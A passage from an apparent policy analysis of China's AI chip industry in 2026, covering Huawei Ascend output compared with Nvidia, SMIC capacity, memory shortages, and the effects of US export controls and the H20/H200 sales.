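Carmakers could have afforded to keep a second supplier in business. The IEA calculates that rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of a car's value and that tripling their price would add only 0.1 per cent to its cost. But a carmaker that paid extra would have borne the full cost of a supply that also protected its competitors. After 2015, few governments outside Japan did enough to address this problem.

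Cheap supply would not restore leverage over a buyer whose government kept the imports out, as France did for 45 years after the Napoleonic Wars. Protection left France with expensive cloth and outdated mills, but it kept its spinning industry. Likewise, renewed sales of American AI chips can win back only the customers that Beijing allows to buy them. The two historical cases differ in too many other ways to prove that protection determined the outcomes, but the mechanism is simple and the timing fits in both.

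A supplier may also find the tactic harder to repeat. The 2010 cuts had already shown buyers that China would restrict exports, and the 2025 controls did so again at much greater cost. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but have paid out little of it so far. Some of this support protects producers against falling prices. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. If Chinese supply pushes the market price below that again, the government will pay the difference and Mountain Pass can stay open.

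## What China's chip industry can make in late 2026

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. That is a quarter as many as Nvidia, but each chip is much weaker, so together they will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. More than two-fifths of that computing power depends on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. China can now design AI chips and print their circuits in large numbers on an older manufacturing process. It is much less capable at making high-bandwidth memory, and it still has no EUV machine that can make chips.

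### What one chip can do

Chinese AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, can do about a million billion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, half as many as the H100. On this basis, Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips about four years behind Nvidia's. The gap is wider against the B300, one of Nvidia's main products in 2026. With the less precise 4-bit numbers that many AI models can now use, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950.

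Tom's Hardware ranks one version of the 950 above the H100. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of number format. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and the 950 is about as fast with 4-bit numbers as the H100 is with 8-bit ones. A buyer whose model works well enough with 4-bit numbers could reasonably treat the two chips as equivalent.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. The 950DT, the better version of its chip, moves 4 terabytes a second, about as much as the H100 and half as much as the B300. The cheaper 950PR moves only 1.6, probably because Huawei built it around a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the question. That stage takes a lot of calculation but needs to fetch less data than writing the answer does.

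On paper, the 950 is weaker than the chip it replaces, the Ascend 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire takes this as a sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips at home. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American rules. Each 910C uses two dies, so that was enough for up to 1.5 million chips. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, so a larger share of the chip is made in China.

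The cost premium is uncertain because Huawei does not publish prices. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a unit of 4-bit computing would cost about 3.4 times as much from Huawei as from Nvidia, while a unit of memory bandwidth would cost the same. But Huawei reportedly expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or $8,000 for each of 1.5 million chips, so $20,000 may be too high even though the 950DT is the expensive version. Huawei's customers also pay more for electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the older 910C chips, draws nearly four times as much power as the comparable Nvidia system.

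### A year's output compared with Nvidia's

A country's AI developers care about the total computing power they can buy, which is the number of chips times the performance of each. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column of the table counts a 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8 of one.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | Equivalent in H100s |
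|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei will make, and Nvidia's average chip is 6.6 times as powerful (3.9 H100s against 0.59). Huawei will therefore produce about 3.8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, a 26-fold gap.

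Other assumptions give different shares. The last two rows of the next table use Epoch AI's figures but leave out the chips that need foreign memory.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, central case | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4–5% |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 1.5 million | 3.8% |
| Epoch AI, top of the range | Not given | 6% |
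| Chips with any Chinese memory | 990,000 | 2.2% |
| Chips with Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 0.5% |

The 2.2 per cent figure is probably the best single measure of what Huawei could make this year if its foreign memory ran out. The 0.5 per cent figure is a better guide to its ability to make chips for work that needs fast memory. Neither figure measures complete independence, because the factories still depend on foreign machines.

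Estimates of Huawei's production have been too low before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire included 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. The research firm IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Some were the 910B, an older and weaker model, so the forecasts underestimated computing power by less than they underestimated the number of chips. Still, McGuire's high case for 2026 is worth taking seriously.

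Huawei is only part of the Chinese industry. Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million cards in 2025, or 41 per cent of the roughly 4 million shipped in China, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million. Among the Chinese makers, Wallstreetcn's *华为“韬定律”新进展* places Alibaba's chip company T-Head second to Huawei with 265,000 cards, followed by Baidu's Kunlunxin and the independent designer Cambricon with about 116,000 each.

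Huawei accounted for half of the Chinese cards but, Epoch AI estimates, about 80 per cent of their computing power. If that share still holds, all Chinese makers will produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, just under 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Comparing Chinese output with Nvidia's alone slightly overstates China's position, because Nvidia uses only about half of the world's HBM and much of the rest goes into AI chips from companies such as Google and AMD.

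### SMIC's factories

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits 224 million, almost twice as many. N+3 is 7-nanometre class or slightly better, and the last Nvidia AI chip made on a 7-nanometre process was the A100 of 2020. By that measure, SMIC is about six years behind.

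Yield, the share of dies that work, is harder to establish because SMIC does not publish it. Defects are scattered over a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of the phone chips work, the same density of defects would give a yield of only 18 per cent for dies the size of those in the 910C (about 665 square millimetres) and about 35 per cent for the smaller dies in the 950 (about 400 square millimetres). SMIC would therefore get roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer with the smaller dies, which is probably why Huawei shrank them.

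Even at that low yield, SMIC would have enough capacity for Huawei's 2026 output. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, conservatively expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. A wafer holds roughly 140 of the Ascend 950's dies. If 35 per cent work, that is about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips. Making 1.07 million Ascend 950s would then take about 43,000 wafers over the year, or 3,600 a month, 6 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity.

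The real share is probably higher, because some chips fail during packaging and new production lines start slowly. SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for Huawei's rivals. But designers can often rescue a die by switching off its faulty part, and Huawei is building its own factories. The estimate leaves enough margin that the supply of compute dies is unlikely to limit Huawei this year. China is short of AI chips in 2026 mainly because it doesn't have enough memory to put in them.

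### High-bandwidth memory

In the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the main hope for replacing it. Forecasters expect CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026.

Little of that has reached customers. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. This doesn't necessarily contradict the forecasts, because a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so most of the capacity CXMT adds in late 2026 won't yield finished chips until 2027. But even if Chinese HBM had supported no chips this year, Huawei's output would have been 120,000 H100-equivalents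 lower, at 3.3 rather than 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, so the conclusion about 2026 doesn't depend much on who is right about CXMT.

Huawei says it designed the 950's memory itself but has not named the manufacturer of the HBM it is shipping, so it is hard to tell how much of this memory is Chinese. Its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, may be no less dependent on foreign memory. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers the chip will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix because Chinese makers cannot supply enough. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the production figures.

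China trails the frontier by about two generations. CXMT is still improving its ordinary memory, and in September the state newspaper Global Times carried the company's announcement that a fifth generation had entered mass production. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) presents this as one of several advances across the industry. Better ordinary memory helps with HBM, but stacking it reliably is a separate skill. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Huawei design with twice as many data connections as the newest Korean HBM. Huawei will present the design at a conference in February 2027. Like a patent, a conference paper may show design skill, but it doesn't show how many stacks a Chinese factory can make.

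According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. Multiplied together, these ratios give the roughly 200-fold gap behind the figure of 0.5 per cent.

### Lithography and other machines

SMIC prints its finest patterns with deep ultraviolet light, which has a much longer wavelength than the light in an EUV machine. It prints the same layer several times with slightly different patterns to draw features smaller than one exposure allows. This works, as the Ascend 950 proves, but each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error. SMIC's best deep ultraviolet machines come from ASML, which has also been selling EUV machines to other chipmakers for years. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a laboratory prototype of an EUV machine by the end of 2025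 that could produce the light but had not made a working chip.

China is much stronger in packaging, the joining of finished dies into one device. Foreign companies have sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET for decades, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already bonds layers of silicon directly to each other, copper to copper. Huawei has used a similar method to put part of a 2026 phone processor on two layers. It reports that this fitted 54 per cent more transistors into the same area and cut power use by 41 per cent. Huawei has not yet done this with an AI chip, which is several times larger and gives off far more heat.

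This strength still depends on imported machines. The Austrian company EV Group supplies equipment for bonding whole wafers, and the Dutch company Besi supplies equipment for bonding single dies to a wafer. American export controls cover neither kind of machine, though they do cover some of the equipment for making the vertical connections between layers. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Chinese chipmakers may be expanding quickly, buying ahead in case of a ban, or both. Either way, they were becoming more dependent on a foreign supplier in the part of chipmaking where China is strongest. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine only in March 2026, and chipmakers normally need a long trial of a new machine before using it on valuable wafers.

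### Software and larger systems

Nvidia's chips are easier to use than Huawei's because developers have spent many years improving CUDA, the software that runs on them. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature. Software can make a large difference to performance. On one Nvidia system, changing only the software that serves a model to users raised output almost fivefold.

On paper, Huawei's 910C is about 80 per cent as fast as Nvidia's H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed 60 per cent as well. If all of Huawei's chips fell short of their specifications by the same proportion, its 2026 output would equal about 2.9 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 3.8 per cent. One comparison by one company is weak evidence for such an adjustment, and programmers may have narrowed the gap since.

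Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports Huawei's announcement that outsiders now make up 61 per cent of CANN's developers and that the project has more than 5,200 active developers a month. Huawei has also published much of the code and built support for CUDA's style of programming into the 950 hardware, which should make existing programs easier to move across. All this is evidence of effort, but it doesn't establish how well the software works.

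Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384. By September 2026 Huawei had installed over 1,000 large systems based on the 910C. If each had 384 chips, together they would hold about 384,000, more than a third of all the 910Cs Huawei will have made by the end of the year. Huawei has also begun selling systems based on the 950. In July it showed one with 1,024 chips, and it plans a version with 8,192.

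In the largest version, neighbouring chips have fast connections, while distant ones share slower links that can become congested. Software has to assign work so that chips exchanging a lot of data are close together, so Huawei's weak software limits the benefit of its strong networking. Huawei has not published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well such a system performs. Connecting chips also does not increase their supply, and a system of 8,192 chips leaves that many fewer for other users.

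### Models trained on domestic chips

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, has trained a language model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, equivalent on paper to about 6,500 H100s. Meituan, a food delivery company, has trained one on about 50,000 domestic accelerators, which would be equivalent to about 40,000 H100s if they were as powerful as 910Cs.

Meituan's run was on the scale of serious AI development. Barnett estimates that a leading model requires 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and Meituan's total falls between those figures. The largest foreign sites were still far bigger. In December 2025 the biggest AI data centre in operation, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the equivalent of about 275,000 Nvidia H200s. The H200's computing speed is close to the H100's, so this was about seven times Meituan's total.

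DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Training is the hardest test of a chip's software because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks, and a fault in a few can stop them all. The China Telecom and Meituan models show that Chinese engineers can now overcome these problems, at least when a company is willing to put in the work. They don't prove that domestic chips are the better choice, since China Telecom is state-owned and may have had political reasons to use them.

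AI models trained on Chinese chips are also poor evidence of China's manufacturing ability. When investigators took apart a 910C, they found compute dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Training a model on 910Cs demonstrates China's ability in chip design and software, but the chips rely partly on Taiwanese and Korean factories. A large model trained entirely on 950s with Chinese memory would be much stronger evidence of independence.

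Most leading Chinese developers have not switched to domestic chips for training. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that companies such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips, then use more domestic ones to run the finished models. Running a model is easier to split among separate groups of chips than training is, so a fault in one group does less harm.

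### Shortage at home

DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Huawei's customers also struggle to get enough of it. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. It also emerged that month that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, telling customers that components were scarce.

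The price rise is better evidence of demand than statements by sellers and developers, because customers who could easily buy something else would not pay the higher price. A seller has an interest in saying that its product is in demand, and a developer in saying that it would do better with more chips. Single orders are also very large compared with supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

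Some developers are responding by designing their own chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, links this to tighter access to Nvidia's chips and the limits of Huawei's capacity and software. A chip designed for one company's models can do more with each transistor. But the new designers will compete for the same scarce memory, so in the short run they may divide China's supply of computing power more than they add to it.

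### Sales abroad

Whether Huawei becomes a new producer depends on its exports, which so far are mostly plans. In September 2026 it was still "exploring" markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a national AI system using 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the statement within a day or so.

There is little public evidence that Huawei has delivered AI chips outside China in large numbers. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that there was no sign of a Chinese company owning and running a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. This does not rule out small sales, trial systems or sales of Huawei's equipment to foreign owners, but it does mean that a government that loses access to Nvidia cannot yet count on Huawei to replace it.

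The United States planned to sell 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025. The GB300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4-bit computation, so matching that order would take about 236,000 Ascend 950s, nearly a sixth of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Huawei could supply them only by turning away Chinese customers who are already short of chips.

The reactors and drones that China sold to Pakistan and the Gulf were not the best on the market, but China had enough of them to sell. The Ascend 950 is probably good enough for many foreign governments that want to run AI models rather than develop the most advanced ones, but it is in short supply. Beijing could still decide to send a few thousand chips to a friendly government for political reasons, which would barely reduce the supply for Chinese developers. For a small country that wants one modest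 data centre, Huawei could become a realistic alternative well before it can supply a Gulf state.

### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by months, while Chinese chips trail by years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download, by finding the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its developer released it a month earlier.

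Other measures give a wider gap. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones, perhaps because some developers tune their models to questions they can see. American companies may also have better models that they have not released. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the true gap, but even ten months is much less than four years.

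The simplest explanation is that Chinese models also run on American chips. In 2025 Nvidia shipped more AI cards in China than all the domestic makers combined, and its average card was probably more powerful. A model trained on those cards is evidence of what Chinese researchers can do with American hardware.

Training one model takes only a small part of a country's computing power. Meituan may have used a cluster equivalent to 40,000 H100s, which is less than 5 per cent of Huawei's output in 2026. A country that is very short of chips can therefore still give a few developers enough to compete.

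Followers also need less computing power than leaders because methods improve and spread. Barnett cites yearly reductions of 3-fold to 60-fold in the computing power needed. At those rates, a developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in 4 to 15 months, provided it learned of the improvements as they came. This roughly matches the range of the measured gaps, although the calculation is too crude to count as confirmation.

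Access to chips only loosely determines how good a company's models are. Amazon can buy Nvidia chips freely, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the best closed models in December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. The gap also depends on how much a company spends on a model, how good its researchers are and whether it releases its best work openly.

A shortage of chips does more damage in ways that these tests do not measure. Developers with less computing power can try fewer ideas before settling on a design. Serving a finished model to hundreds of millions of people also takes far more chips than answering a set of test questions, and a company that is short of them has to charge more, limit use or offer a smaller model.

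## How far export controls caused China's chip drive

China set out to make its own chips at least 12 years before the United States began cutting off leading Chinese technology firms in 2018, so export controls did not start the drive. But they gave the many Chinese companies that had preferred foreign chips and tools a reason to join it. It is less clear whether the controls also brought forward the date when China can do without foreign suppliers, because from 2019 they took away tools and expertise as well as chips. In 2025 and 2026 Washington let Nvidia sell some restricted AI chips to China, but Beijing kept most of them out. Renewed sales had apparently come too late to restore China's dependence, though China might have stayed dependent if sales had never stopped.

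### Chinese policy and foreign controls

| Date | Chinese policy | Controls by the United States and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | | A US review confirms the policy of selling China only older chipmaking tools |
| 2006 | A 15-year science plan calls for self-sufficiency in chips | |
| 2014 | National chip fund of about 139 billion yuan | |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025, with a roadmap of numerical targets | |
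| April 2018 | | Ban on supplying ZTE |
| May 2019 | | Huawei joins the Entity List |
| July 2019 | | The Netherlands cancels a licence to send EUV equipment to SMIC |
| October 2019 | Second chip fund of about 204 billion yuan | |
| December 2020 | | SMIC joins the Entity List |
| October 2022 | | Controls on AI chips and advanced tools, some covering all of China |
| October 2023 | | Tighter controls on both |
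| May 2024 | Third chip fund of 344 billion yuan | |
| December 2024 | | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| April 2025 | | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip |
| January 2026 | | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's better H200 chip |
| November 2026 | | Rule on renting American chips in third countries |

The ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, was the first big shock. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and in April 2018 the US Commerce Department forbade American firms to supply it. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and recovered only because Washington lifted the ban that July.

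The order of events suggests that the drive came first, but China's access to foreign technology was already restricted before 2018. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written by Gregory Allen in late 2024, says the policy of keeping the newest chipmaking tools from China began decades before the ZTE case. The Chinese planners who called for self-sufficiency in 2006 already faced a mild form of denial, so even their plan is not reliable evidence of what China would have done with unrestricted supply.

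### Goals and money before 2018

The 2015 roadmap set a target for Chinese firms to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020 and 30 per cent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025. It also called for China to build its own immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Immersion machines print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Allen concludes that China had decided to replace foreign tools whatever Washington did.

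Subsidies also began before 2018. The national chip fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015. Allen's other example, the $1.3 billion in state support that the toolmaker Naura received in 2021, is less convincing. It came before the controls of October 2022 but three years after the ZTE ban, so it could itself have been a response to technology denial.

The three national funds changed little in size relative to China's economy. The first equalled about 0.22 per cent of a year's GDP, the second 0.21 per cent and the third 0.26 per cent, although the third was as large as the first two combined in absolute terms. By this measure, the central government's effort barely changed after ZTE and rose modestly after October 2022. The measure omits support from local governments, state banks and tax breaks, which makes up much of the total and may have grown more. Allen reports that Beijing told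 local governments after ZTE to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry.

China has also built strong industries in technologies that other countries did not try to withhold. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. In electric cars, Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and trained local suppliers, which now serve its Chinese competitors too. These cases make it plausible that China would have pursued chips without the controls. Tesla's case also shows that a foreign company can speed up indigenization by operating in China and training local firms.

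### What changed after the ZTE ban

Before 2018 the Chinese government could pay a domestic toolmaker to develop a machine, but it had trouble getting chipmakers to use the machine. Suppose testing a domestic machine costs a chipmaker $4 million in spoiled wafers and lost time. A chipmaker that is sure of its foreign supplier has no reason to run the test. But if the chipmaker sees a one-in-five chance of losing that supplier, and having a tested replacement would then save it $50 million, the test is worth $10 million.

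The case of the memory maker YMTC fits this reasoning. In 2019 it began removing American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. It also formed partnerships with several Chinese toolmakers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, but its managers had seen what happened to ZTE and feared the same treatment. Pony Ma, the chairman of the internet company Tencent, said in May 2018 that the ZTE affair had exposed how much China's success in mobile payments depended on chips and operating systems.

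This is good evidence that the controls changed what Chinese companies wanted. Allen accepts it, but points out that wanting a domestic supplier is not the same as getting one sooner. The data on chipmaking tools support that distinction:

- Research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015, three years before the ZTE ban. Growth slowed somewhat after 2021, although it remained high.
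- In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought in China by CSIS's count, or about 15 per cent by that of Bernstein, a research firm. Almost all of it was for older kinds of chip.
- The three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024.

Chinese chipmakers responded to the controls by buying foreign tools early, in case a later rule stopped them. Foreign toolmakers did not lose sales, as they should have if the controls had mainly pushed chipmakers towards Chinese machines. By July 2024 the heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, expected Chinese orders to fall because customers were still struggling to absorb what they had bought. Fear of a cutoff can therefore raise imports for several years and leave domestic toolmakers with fewer orders than they would otherwise get.

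Some of the change also came from China buying foreign equipment shipped from outside the United States. In 2016 the three American firms' sales in China were about 1.1 times as large as all US exports of chipmaking equipment to China. By 2024 they were 3.1 times as large, because the firms increasingly shipped from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Some Chinese customers now ask toolmakers to keep American citizens out of the supply chain. These shifts weaken Washington's leverage without making China more self-sufficient.

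Allen suggests that between 2018 and 2020 the controls made the Chinese government and chipmakers keener on domestic tools, while Chinese toolmakers could still buy American parts and hire American experts. From October 2022 the toolmakers lost that help, and their growth slowed. If Allen is right, the threat of losing American technology sped up the industry's growth more than the loss itself did. But stockpiling could also explain the slowdown, as Allen acknowledges, and very fast growth usually slows as firms get bigger.

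Other analysts at the same institute think the controls have backfired. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that Beijing used to spend mainly on chip factories because it assumed it would keep access to Western technology, and that after the controls it began spending heavily on research as well. Their best example is Huawei, which seemed doomed when it lost American supplies in 2019. By 2024 it was selling a phone with 33 Chinese components and five from elsewhere.

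Their account of Beijing's change of priorities is persuasive, but several of their examples show less independence than they seem to. One is a count of components, which gives a screw the same weight as a processor. DeepSeek, whose R1 model they treat as a sign of Chinese innovation under pressure, trained its models on Nvidia chips. Huawei's recovery in AI chips relied heavily on dies that it obtained from TSMC through shell companies. They also don't estimate how far China would have got with continued supply.

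By the end of 2025 Beijing was reportedly telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese firms. The 2015 roadmap had set similar targets, but chipmakers had largely been free to ignore them. Such an order would have been much harder to obey in 2015, when fewer Chinese machines worked well enough. The export controls probably made chipmakers less likely to resist the current order.

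### Controls on chips and controls on tools

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools. The chip restrictions give Chinese chip designers customers, while the tool restrictions limit how many chips they can get made, so the change in Chinese output since then reflects two opposing effects.

Controls on chipmaking tools also create a captive market for Chinese toolmakers, but they deprive the chipmakers in that market of foreign help. Foreign toolmakers used to help Chinese customers plan factories, install machines and fix faults, and sometimes carried out research on advanced processes for them. After October 2022 they could legally do this only for older kinds of chip.

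The older American policy used a sliding scale, which let China buy tools a few years behind the best as the best improved. The Biden administration said it would end this approach. If China may always buy tools that are five years old, then in 2030 it can import the best tools of 2025, and Chinese toolmakers have to compete with them. If the limit instead stays at the level of 2022, then in 2030 Chinese toolmakers don't have to compete with imports that include the last eight years of improvements. A fixed limit therefore holds China back more than a sliding one at first, but it gives domestic toolmakers a protected market that grows every year.

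Tools are also easier to control than chips, much as supercomputers were in the Cold War. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell note that they are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain, whereas smugglers can easily hide chips.

China has made the least progress in some of the areas where controls have been strictest. In September 2024 Bernstein expected it to beat the targets it set in 2015 for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. Bernstein attributed the difference to how complex each market and technology was. This pattern contradicts the simple claim that stricter controls produce faster substitution, but it is not good evidence that the controls worked, because Washington chose to restrict goods that China would find hard to make.

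Congress is now considering a much stricter tool ban, the MATCH Act. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, the bill would cover immersion lithography machines and support for equipment already in China, and would give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules. The Dutch government is resisting the bill, which could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). SMIC prints its best chips on ASML's immersion machines, so losing maintenance could reduce its output long before a Chinese replacement is ready.

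ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Dassen is well placed to know, but ASML has a commercial interest in opposing the bill, since it expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China. However, Dassen told investors in July 2024 that ASML's forecasts did not depend on which country produced the world's chips. If so, some of the $9 billion would return as orders from other countries, and ASML would have more to fear from a future Chinese competitor than from the lost sales.

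### The H20 and H200 offers

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

| Offer | What Washington allowed | What Beijing did | Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, early 2025 | Sales without a licence until April | Encouraged domestic chips but let firms buy | $4.6 billion in the quarter to April |
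| H20, from July 2025 | Licensed sales, with 15% of revenue going to the US government | Questioned the chip's security and urged firms not to buy | About $50 million in the quarter to October |
| H200, January to July 2026 | Case-by-case licences and a 25% tariff | Restricted imports | "Minimal" |
| H200, August to November 2026 | The same | Let in small batches | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, then none |

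The H20 figures are the best evidence that a ban can do lasting damage to a supplier's position. Sales of the chip fell from $4.6 billion a quarter to almost nothing after a ban of about three months. But Chinese firms had rushed to order H20s before April, so the first figure was unusually high and they needed fewer afterwards. American officials also made the offer less attractive. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave buyers good reason to expect the United States to use that leverage later.

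The H200 was a more serious offer because it was a much better chip. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips come from Taiwan and had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect its tariff. Yet in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that few H200s had been shipped. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that this applied to Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

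Slow American licensing probably does not explain the whole shortfall. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter say Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. Beijing was also holding up purchases. ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August, under Chinese import licences. Each had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

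Many more chips were in storage in Hong Kong, about 600,000 according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Spread over 600,000 chips, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the latest quarter would come to $4,000 each, far below any plausible price, and there had been hardly any sales before that. Either Nvidia had moved most of the chips to Hong Kong without yet counting them as sold, or the estimate is too high.

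If that estimate is even roughly right, Beijing's policy was depriving Chinese developers of a lot of computing power while they were complaining of shortages. The chips in Hong Kong would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. A government that mainly wanted the best AI models next year would have let them in.

On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping the H200 to China. She did not explain why or say whether sales might resume.

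A day or two earlier the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese users from evading the restrictions by renting American chips in third countries. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need extra licences. Chinese developers may lose much of their computing power. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports signs that every leading Chinese model was trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly at data centres abroad.

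### Whether selling could have kept China dependent

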